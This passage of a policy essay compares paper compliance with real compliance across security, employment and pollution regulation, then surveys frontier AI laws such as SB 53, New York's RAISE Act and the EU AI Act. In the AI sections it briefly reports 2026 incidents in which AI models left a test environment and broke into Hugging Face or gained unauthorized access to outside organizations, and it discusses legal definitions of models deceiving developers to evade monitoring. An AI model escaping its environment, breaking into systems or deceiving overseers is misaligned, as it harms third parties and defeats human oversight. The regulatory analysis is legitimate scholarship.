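Their account of their own conduct is easier to believe because it reflects badly on them. The main author's company negotiated the price down from 15,000 dollars to 6,000. It could publish a web page listing its security measures before it had done any work, and the author says the page helped it win business. The staff knew that the template policies described safeguards the company did not have, but adopted them anyway because nobody had time to rewrite them. By this account, the company was willing to buy inaccurate documents, at least until their quality became public.

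### A defence for firms that follow a framework

A legislature can raise the value of a framework by giving firms that follow it a defence in court. Ohio's 2018 Data Protection Act, for example, shields a business from liability for a data breach if the business has implemented appropriate controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) cites the law as an example of recent hopes that NIST's work could offer a quick fix for the problem of software liability by giving companies a simple way to show that they took reasonable care.

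The law is attractive because a firm learns in advance what will count as reasonable and benefits from its work even if an attacker later gets through. But the law's effect depends on what a court accepts as proof that a firm implemented the framework, which the earlier sanction model can illustrate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a breach leads to a lawsuit worth 100 million dollars and that, without any special defence, a firm with only documents has a 30% chance of losing, while a firm with working controls has a 10% chance.

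| What the court requires for the defence | Chance of losing, documents only | Chance of losing, working controls | What working controls save |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence available | 30% | 10% | 20 million |
| A written programme that cites the framework | 5% | 5% | Nothing |
| Proof that the controls worked in practice | 30% | 2% | 28 million |

The same statute could therefore strengthen or destroy the incentive to do the work. American judges have a record of deferring to employers' grievance procedures, which is a reason to worry about the second row. The European court insists on examining a firm's measures concretely, which is closer to the third row.

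Regulators who avoid lists risk a different problem, which is that courts may find their orders too vague to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to maintain a reasonable security programme. The order did not tell the company to stop any specific practice, and the court thought no judge could decide whether the company had obeyed it. After such a ruling, an agency that wants an enforceable order has to name particular measures.

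### SolarWinds and what firms may say about themselves

Regulators can also judge whether a firm described its security truthfully, rather than judging the security itself. The most prominent attempt was the SEC's case against SolarWinds, a software company. Inside Privacy's *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses SolarWinds Litigation* describes the attack known as Sunburst, in which state-backed hackers compromised the company's Orion product and used it to enter the systems of many public companies and government agencies. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for fraud, alleging that they had lied about the company's security practices and risks. The SEC had never before sued an individual over a cybersecurity incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*.

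In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the case. The surviving fraud claims concerned the Security Statement, a description of its practices that the company had posted on its website. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, the judge found that the company's other public statements before the attack were too vague to be fraudulent, and that its reports to investors in December 2020 were not misleading. The judge also held that the legal duty to keep internal accounting controls does not extend to cybersecurity controls. One trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, so the SEC could still try to use that duty against another company.

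No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. The two sides told the judge in July 2025 that they had agreed to settle, and on 20 November the SEC dropped the case permanently. *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the SEC's decision to drop the case to the agency's discretion and adds that it does not necessarily reflect the SEC's position on any other case.

Under the 2024 ruling, a firm can face a fraud claim if it describes its security controls in detail and the details are wrong, but probably not if it merely says it takes security seriously. This distinction is fair to investors, who can't rely on a platitude. But it also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to delete the specific statements, which are the only ones an outsider could check.

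### The case for checklists

Much of this evidence shows checklists failing, but many organizations would not replace them with a thoughtful security programme. The electricity expert had audited some facilities that went beyond the standard and others that did only what it required. Facilities of the second kind have no security beyond the list, so adding a good item to it protects people whom an appeal to professional judgement would not.

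Some items clearly belong on a security checklist. Angst and colleagues, whose results might seem to count against security technology, insist that every organization needs a firewall to block constant illegitimate attempts to connect. Basic tools like this were only a small part of what they measured, and nearly every hospital could be expected to have them, so their study offers little evidence about the harm of going without. They also cite earlier research, in hospitals and elsewhere, that linked greater security resources to fewer incidents. The experts who reviewed the card and electricity standards both named a second proof of identity at login as a useful extra defence.

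A prompt response to one alert would probably have contained Capita's breach, which shows how much a single control can matter. Capita would have passed a checklist that required a policy on alerts, even though it would have failed a check of its response times for the previous month.

The best checklist items are ones an inspector can test without relying on the firm's account. For example, an assessor can try to log in without the second proof of identity. The card standard asked assessors to look at only a sample when checking for stray card numbers. Because card numbers follow a known format, Stevens and colleagues wanted assessors to search every relevant system with automated tools. Such a search tests the result itself, so a firm can't pass it by writing a better policy.

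Staff who must document all 851 controls on a checklist have less time for the dozen that stop most attacks, and an auditor who gives every control equal attention will miss the same dozen. Insurers are well placed to identify which controls belong on a shorter list because they can compare the controls applicants report with those applicants' later claims, although some applicants will fill in the insurers' forms carelessly too.

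Any list also needs an owner who revises it as attackers change their methods. Stevens and colleagues found no clear channel for reporting flaws in any of the three standards. After they reached the card council through one of its members, the council quickly made one change and considered others. They contacted the IRS nine times in three months and received only automated replies.

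## What makes formal compliance become real

Capita had security policies and Target had a certificate when attackers broke into their systems. Other organizations adopt similar policies and certifications and put them into practice. To find out why some follow through, researchers have to compare organizations that have similar paperwork but work under different conditions. Few have done so, and nearly all of them studied something they could count, such as managers, chemical releases or particles from a chimney.

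### Putting someone in charge

By 2006, American employers had run diversity programmes for decades, and courts had often accepted these as signs of good faith. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) tested which programmes worked. Larger private employers must report their workforce by race, sex and job category to the EEOC every year. Kalev and colleagues obtained the reports for 1971 to 2002 and asked personnel managers at a random sample of workplaces when each programme had begun and ended. Their final sample had 708 workplaces, with a median of 25 years of data each.

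They compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a programme, allowing for national trends and for changes in its size, labour market and legal troubles. Stable differences between employers, such as a founder's lasting commitment to diversity, therefore can't explain the results. The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed after adoption. "No clear change" means the estimate could easily be due to chance.

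| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking programme | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
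| Mentoring programme | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

Affirmative action plans, committees and full-time staff make a person or group responsible for the result. Under a plan, the employer compares its workforce with the available labour every year, sets goals and names an officer to pursue them. A committee of people from different departments proposes remedies and checks progress. Only these three measures raised the odds for at least two groups without lowering them for any.

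The gains were small in absolute terms. In a workplace with 100 managers, a committee would add an average of about three white women but fewer than 0.5 black women, because black women held only 1.4% of these jobs to begin with.

Training was more common than committees or diversity staff. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces used it, while 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time diversity staff. Training is a clear example of means-ends decoupling, because employers did hold the sessions. Nearly all of them used live instructors, and 70% made attendance compulsory for managers. Training had better results at federal contractors, which typically have to assign someone responsibility for compliance. At those firms, it was associated with 11% higher odds for white women and 9% higher odds for black men. At other firms, it was associated with 9% lower odds for white women and 11% lower odds for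 black women.

Kalev and colleagues also counted formal personnel policies, such as job descriptions, performance evaluations and written guidelines for hiring and dismissal. Each additional policy was associated with about 1.5% lower odds for black women and black men.

The evidence is less clear on how much power the responsible person needs. The federal rule on affirmative action plans requires an officer with authority, resources and access to top management. But the survey recorded only whether a post or committee existed, so its averages combine officers who could block a promotion with officers who had little influence. In an earlier study, Lauren Edelman and Stephen Petterson had found that equal opportunity departments did not increase diversity directly, but expanded recruitment programmes, which did increase it. An officer may therefore be useful mainly for starting other measures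 and seeing them through.

Employers chose whether to adopt these programmes, so the programmes may not have caused the changes that followed. A new chief executive who wanted more women in management might set up a committee and promote women in the same year, and the committee would appear to have caused the promotions. Kalev and colleagues checked whether the two or three years before adoption were already unusual, which could indicate an earlier cause such as a looming lawsuit. Their results barely changed, which makes an earlier cause less likely but doesn't rule out that employers became more committed to promoting women at the same time as they set up the committee.

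Their outcome was also countable. Officers who could see each year how many women their firm had promoted knew whether they were making progress. The share of women in management is not the same as fair treatment, and a committee responsible for "fairness" without such a figure might have achieved less.

### Inspection and threats

Signing a federal contract brings an employer under affirmative action rules, but Kalev and colleagues found that this alone did not increase diversity in management. A compliance review, in which federal officials examine a contractor's record, was associated with about 8% higher odds of being in management for white women and for black men, but only 32% of the contractors ever had a review. Discrimination lawsuits were associated with 15% higher odds for white women and smaller increases for black women and black men. Employers apparently responded more to scrutiny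 of their conduct than to the legal duty itself.

A similar pattern appears in pollution control. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to finding, reporting and correcting their own violations in return for lower penalties. These facilities were more likely to keep this promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely to do so when they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were also significantly less likely to follow through.

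Inspection and threats affect different parts of the earlier sanction model, though both may look like tough enforcement. Close inspection makes the regulator more likely to catch a firm that has only documents, but no more likely to sanction one that has done the work. A threat gives a firm a reason to sign a promise, but once the firm signs, the threat recedes and the promise has served its purpose.

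There are two explanations for the weaker results under threat. Threats may undermine a facility's existing motives, so that managers who would have policed themselves out of pride come to see their promise as a way to avoid punishment. Or threats may bring in facilities that were never willing to police themselves. If threats undermine motives, regulators should make fewer of them. If they only bring in the unwilling, they do no harm among the willing, and regulators should more often inspect the facilities that signed under pressure. A regulator would have to threaten facilities chosen at random to learn which explanation is right.

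Bromley and colleagues cite research by Klaus Weber and others on the worldwide spread of stock exchanges, which also found more decoupling where countries had set up an exchange under coercion. But the lawsuits in the employment data show that sanctions can work too, at least when they follow an actual complaint. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a firm's own motives but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

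### Who pays the auditor

The strongest evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the readings, although the rules looked strict. Auditors had to be recertified every two years and could lose their certification for a false report. No team could audit more than 15 plants, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

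Everyone involved in the Gujarat audits knew that the reports were unreliable and carried on anyway. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper one would have cost most of them, so auditors must often have skipped measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them. This differs from Meyer and Rowan's account, in which people tactfully avoid learning that a ceremony is empty.

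Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. They took all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions and randomly chose half for a new arrangement:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
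- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings at the same spot, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how well its readings matched the repeated ones.

Late in the second year, the agency also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old arrangement. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, presumably because a much lower reading would have looked suspicious. Duflo and colleagues report that auditors found 7% of plants over the limit for particulate matter when the true figure was 59%.

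The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. The new arrangement therefore changed how auditors behaved and did not merely replace dishonest auditors with honest ones.

In a survey about six months after the last audit visits, pollution at plants under the new arrangement was 0.21 standard deviations lower, roughly a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so these plants risked the most from an honest report. Truthful audits would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

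Re-checking a fifth of the readings can be enough to detect falsification. If an audit team falsifies one reading at each of 15 plants under the new arrangement, the chance that none of the false readings is re-checked is $0.8^{15}$, or about 3.5%. One mismatch proves little, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day. But if a team's readings are nearly always lower than the repeated ones, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

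Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, or how much of the 80% improvement would remain without the re-checks. They have some non-randomized evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped separately. This matters for other laws because the changes have different requirements. A government could assign auditors and pay them centrally in almost any field, including privacy and employment, but re-checks and payment for accuracy need an outcome that someone can measure again. A second agency can put a probe in the same chimney, but a second reviewer of a privacy assessment can only say whether the two reviewers agree, and they may agree because they learned from the same template.

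Gujarat's old system shows that compulsory rotation of auditors is a weak reform by itself. Three former SEC chairmen recommended rotation when Congress was preparing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, though Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat already limited how long an audit firm could stay with a plant, but auditors still misreported because each new one was looking for its next client.

### Plans that pay for themselves

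The Massachusetts survey of plants that had to plan for fewer toxic chemicals had no comparison group and relied on what the plants reported. In 2007 the economist Lori Bennear published a better test of management-based regulation. She compared about 31,000 manufacturing plants, some in the 14 American states whose laws required manufacturers to plan for lower toxic pollution and the rest in other states. Plants under these laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others and did more to reduce pollution at its source. The difference lasted about six years.

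This is good evidence that a planning duty can change conduct even when the law sets no target. The fading effect also fits Coglianese and Lazer's point about overlooked savings, since a plant can discover only once that it wastes solvent. However, plants estimated and reported their own releases, and only above certain thresholds, so some of the reported reduction may not have occurred.

Customers can supply the commercial motive instead. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied Chinese firms certified under ISO standards, which cover matters such as quality control and environmental management. The firms chose how far to comply based on their customers' preferences, monitoring and expected sanctions, and on their own capabilities. A certificate was therefore a better sign of real compliance when the buyer cared about the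 subject and checked. This helps more with product quality, which buyers experience themselves, than with pollution in a distant river.

Real compliance depends on capability as well as motive. The hospital study could not distinguish hospitals that only pretended to comply from those that could not afford to, and neither better inspection nor more demanding customers would give a poor hospital more engineers.

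### How a ceremony acquires force

Westphal and Zajac suspected that early adopters of executive incentive plans were serious and that later ones wanted to look respectable. If the same was true of the practices in the employment study, they should have achieved less among later adopters. Kalev and colleagues compared the first 15, 25 and 40% of adopters with the rest and found no such difference. Motives may not have varied with timing in this case. A more interesting possibility is that an officer or committee does some good even when the employer appointed it for show.

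A 2010 study by the sociologist András Tilcsik describes how formal compliance became real at a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency adopted a formal method for calculating its budget allocations because outsiders expected one. Its established officials kept allocating money at their own discretion and treated the calculations as a ritual. But the calculations had to look convincing, so the agency hired people trained to produce them. These people believed in the method, and as they gained numbers and influence, they brought actual spending closer to the formula.

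The process depends on the symbol needing skilled people to maintain it. They have to bring convictions or professional standards from outside and stay long enough to gain influence. Their work also has to produce records that show the gap, as the agency's calculations did whenever someone compared them with its spending. A firm that buys finished policies from a software vendor gets the documents without the people, so it is less likely to change in this way. The company can also influence the specialists, who may gradually adopt its view of risk, as Waldman's privacy officers illustrate.

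A gap between policy and practice can also close quickly because someone in authority decides to close it. For a 2010 study, Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban American elementary school. The school had long professed accountability while teachers ran their classrooms as they liked, much as Meyer and Rowan would have expected. Then a new principal with a mandate to enforce accountability began to monitor classrooms closely. Practice began to match policy, and the school fell into turmoil. Teachers no longer knew what others expected of them, lost the autonomy around which they had built their work, and organized against the principal.

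Meyer and Rowan predicted that inspection would damage morale, and at this school it did. The case shows that an informal way of working can have real value to the people who do it, and that a leader who abolishes it needs to put something in its place. It doesn't show that enforcement was a mistake, because teachers' distress doesn't measure what children learned. The agency Tilcsik studied avoided some of this conflict because its people changed along with the practice, but that took years.

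Unrealistic goals can also change what organizations do. Jonathan Leonard's study of 3,091 federal contractors, cited by Kalev and colleagues, found that almost no employer reached the wildly optimistic goals in its affirmative action plan. But employers that set higher goals for hiring women and black workers changed more. Capita's missed target for alerts was similarly useful.

An organization's reasons for adopting a practice also seem to affect whether it becomes routine. Bromley and colleagues interviewed charities and found three kinds of reasons for writing a strategic plan, which they call associational, managerial and opportunistic. A funder might demand a plan, a board member might suggest one, or a director might learn about planning on a course. They then examined how these reasons combined with features of the organization, because they thought no single factor decides whether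 a plan becomes routine.

A routine that people take seriously can still be useless. Bromley and colleagues draw on Michael Power's work on auditing to describe employees who absorb the values of an audit and meet its demands for information even when this has no effect on performance or harms it. If the budget formula in Tilcsik's agency had been bad, the new staff's sincere use of it would have replaced policy-practice decoupling with means-ends decoupling.

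### Comparing the predictors

Nearly all of the stronger evidence comes from outcomes that someone could measure, partly because researchers can't show that a condition improves results without measuring them. The same condition may well help where nobody can measure the outcome. But measurement may also be part of what made the condition work, as it was for the Gujarat re-checks. Without a measure, an inspector may rely on documents instead, as judges tended to when ruling on an employer's intent.

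Some conditions have hardly been tested properly. The self-policing programme that Short and Toffel studied offered firms lower penalties for disclosure, while companies that reported weak financial controls got no such offer. But nobody has compared otherwise similar firms that differ only in the consequences they face for candour. The effect of visibility is also hard to isolate, because exposure changes conduct only if someone reacts to it.

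In the table, "strong" means that an experiment or several independent comparisons support the predictor. "Moderate" means at least one good comparison without random assignment, and "weak" means case studies, interviews or inference from related findings.

| Predictor of substantive compliance | Main evidence | Strength | Tested only where someone could measure the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure becomes visible later | Restatements and tests of apps' data flows exposed false claims, but companies that had hidden weak controls did not fare worse | Weak | Yes |
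| Inspectors examine operations instead of documents | Duflo and colleagues on repeated readings; Short and Toffel on close surveillance; Kalev and colleagues on compliance reviews | Strong for inspection in general, moderate for examining operations in particular | Yes |
| The responsible officer has authority | Kalev and colleagues on plans, committees and staff, though they recorded posts and not powers | Moderate for responsibility, weak for authority | Yes |
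| Candour costs the firm little | Penalties after disclosure of weak financial controls; fines on electricity companies for weaknesses they reported themselves | Moderate that candour is costly, weak that lowering the cost improves conduct | Mostly: the best evidence depends on restatements |
| Someone other than the firm chooses and pays the assessor | Duflo and colleagues on random assignment and central payment | Strong for the whole package, unknown for payment alone | Yes |
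| Staff are committed to the goal | Tilcsik's agency; Hallett's school; interviews with privacy officers | Weak | No, but the two case studies show whether practice followed policy, not whether the policy worked |
| Compliance also serves the firm's commercial interest | Christmann and Taylor on customers' monitoring; Bennear on planning laws | Moderate | Partly: Bennear had figures for toxic releases, while Christmann and Taylor studied compliance with a standard's requirements |

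## What AI laws now require and how companies have responded

By early December 2026, the EU and three American states had passed laws governing developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on these developers since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has the third state law, which is covered in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging in the United States and abroad that developers should publish safety frameworks and carry them out.

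A frontier safety framework is a developer's published document explaining how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Laws that rely on such documents are management-based regulation, like the rules that require chemical plants to write hazard plans. Neither the AI Act nor the California and New York laws require a model to be aligned.

### California makes developers keep their own promises

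SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers of these models with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), these developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

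The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, its use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. The law doesn't set the thresholds or prescribe any tests. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved, before or when it releases a new model. A developer that involved no outside evaluators could apparently comply by disclosing that.

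The legislature's findings describe frameworks as a practice that the major developers had already "voluntarily established", and New York's findings repeat the point almost word for word. Company practice thus became law without passing through the courts, as it did in the American privacy bills that Waldman studied. But the law also gave these promises some force, because a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

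That is a small sum for these companies. Even if the attorney general detects every breach and never penalizes a developer that complied, the fine for one violation can't justify spending more than 1 million dollars to avoid it. A company at the revenue threshold takes in nearly 10 million dollars a week, so a short delay to an important release could easily cost more than the fine.

A developer may also rewrite its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve either. Read literally, the rule lets a developer weaken a promise, release a model and publish the justification three weeks later. The rule still creates a public record of every material change, so outsiders can see whether the promises are getting weaker.

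SB 53 treats misalignment as both a risk that developers must plan for and an event they must report. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law penalizes developers for failing to report the deception but not for the deception itself. A developer that monitors its models closely will have more to report than one that doesn't, a problem that also arises under Sarbanes-Oxley, where executives certify only what they know.

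The definition also leaves out some serious events. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A break-in like this that injures nobody and causes no catastrophic damage counts as a critical safety incident only if the model also deceived its developer in the way described above.

An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, this requirement was removed in response to opposition, as was a $100 million revenue threshold that would have covered more companies. The bill kept its whistleblower protection, which bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing these risks who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee shows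 that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. Because these employees can see what outsiders can't, the protection may do more to expose a neglected framework than the published documents do.

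### New York adds a regulator

New York passed its law in 2025 and amended it to match California's more closely. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two states' rules on frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject. That phrase could matter if a developer tries to protect itself with a vague framework.

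New York also gives developers less time to report critical incidents. They have 72 hours after determining that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so. This makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation, but it still doesn't require developers to look for incidents. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

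The most important addition may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers. It can write rules and ask for more information, including what happened after an incident. Large developers cannot operate in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but the statute requires only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The office may require more.

### Europe asks for tests and mitigation

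The EU's AI Act applies more widely than California's law and gives regulators stronger powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model adequately secure. The duties to mitigate risk and provide security come closest to requiring an outcome, but the Act doesn't define how much of either is enough, just as the GDPR doesn't define "appropriate" security.

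Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission approved in August 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter must write a framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They must always consider four risks, one of which is loss of control, and must examine a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, including any misalignment with human intent. If the risk is unacceptable, they must not proceed. But each developer defines "acceptable" in its own framework, so two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model without breaking the Code. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

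Recital 110 of the Act lists control problems relating to "alignment with human intent" among the risks that deserve attention. Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that recitals aren't directly binding, but that the EU's highest court interprets a law's binding articles in light of its stated purposes. A court could therefore decide that a developer has to mitigate the risk of misalignment, but it would still be judging the developer's efforts rather than requiring an aligned model.

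The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access and evaluate models, order corrective measures, and impose fines (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine would be €600 million, enough that it could affect a decision about a release. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall a model (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

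The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all.

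A regulator that rejects a company's first set of documents is examining compliance more closely than the American judges who accepted grievance procedures unexamined. But a regulator that requests information still relies on the company's own account. Evaluating a model is closer to the repeated pollution readings in Gujarat, because the regulator can run the test itself. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, so it will have to choose its cases carefully.

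The table sorts the main duties by what a developer has to produce.

| Kind of duty | AI Act and Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Technical documentation; under the Code, a framework and a report on each model | A framework, a report on each model, and regular summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts |
| Role | Under the Code, clear responsibility for managing systemic risk | Internal governance of the developer's choosing; an anonymous reporting channel | Internal governance of the developer's choosing; named contacts |
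| Test | Model evaluation, including simulated attacks | None prescribed, but the developer must carry out those its framework promises | As in SB 53 |
| Incident report | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger to life | Critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger to life |
| Outcome | Mitigated systemic risk and adequate security, with no defined level | None | None |
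| Alignment itself | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### What Congress and the White House would add

Three federal proposals, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would move some of the checking from developers to outside parties. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both of these acts rely on independent verification organizations to do the testing.

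The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This comes closer to an alignment duty than anything in force, because developers would have to pay for harm they didn't intend. Liability wouldn't require anyone to measure a model's goals in advance, but it can't be enforced when harm goes unnoticed or can't be traced to the model. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

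SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have made voluntary commitments to the White House. Each agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Each company picks its own auditor and the commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so the arrangement resembles the old system in Gujarat more than the reformed one.

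Incident reporting may no longer be voluntary at the federal level. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that in October the administration ordered AI companies to report and remedy security incidents, without specifying penalties.

### New York City's hiring law

The frontier laws are too new for a long record of compliance, but New York City has regulated the use of AI in hiring and promotion since 2023. Local Law 144 requires employers that screen candidates with an automated tool to have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before they use it. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law doesn't forbid them from using a tool that does badly in the audit.

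For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required audits and notices from 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found that only 18 employers (about 5%) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools. Others may have used them but decided that the law didn't apply, since it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules limit this phrase to cases where the employer relies on a tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. The law doesn't cover an employer that treats the score as just one consideration among several, and applicants can't see how much weight the score received. Wright and colleagues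 call this "null compliance", because an employer with no audit may have either obeyed the law or broken it.

The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool covered by the law, which nobody outside the companies knows. With 18 audits, the rate would be 46% if 10% of the employers used one and 8% if 60% did.

The published audits were also suspiciously favourable. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, which means that the tool selected each group at least 80% as often as the most favoured group. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign. The tools may have been fair, but an employer whose audit looked bad had a strong reason to decide that the law didn't cover its tool, since publishing the result could invite a discrimination lawsuit. Companies that disclosed weak financial controls faced a similar penalty.

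New York State's comptroller later audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but it received only two in the law's first two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls didn't reach the right place. Complaints were a poor basis for enforcement in any case, because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them and are even less likely to know whether it was audited.

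### Staying outside the law

An employer that gives a score slightly less weight to escape Local Law 144 no longer has a duty under that law, so its conduct isn't symbolic compliance. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the term "avoision" for conduct on the line between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. In their study, avoision must obey the letter of the law, defeat its purpose and save the company money.

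A company might try to escape the AI Act's requirements in three ways. First, it may try to avoid the whole Act, such as by having a person nominally approve each output so that the system looks less autonomous. People tend to rely too much on advice from AI, so the reviewer may change very little. Second, it may claim an exemption, such as the one for scientific research. Japan used a similar exemption from international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. Third, it may try to fit into a category with lighter duties under the Act. Chrysler did something similar with vehicle rules when it imported a vehicle as a passenger car to avoid a tax on light trucks, then removed the rear seats so that it could meet the easier environmental rules for light trucks.

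Companies have a financial incentive to avoid the AI Act's requirements. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Most of their examples of avoision come from other industries, and they acknowledge that they found little documented avoision of the AI Act, which was still new. Their taxonomy can therefore help identify avoision but doesn't measure how common it is.

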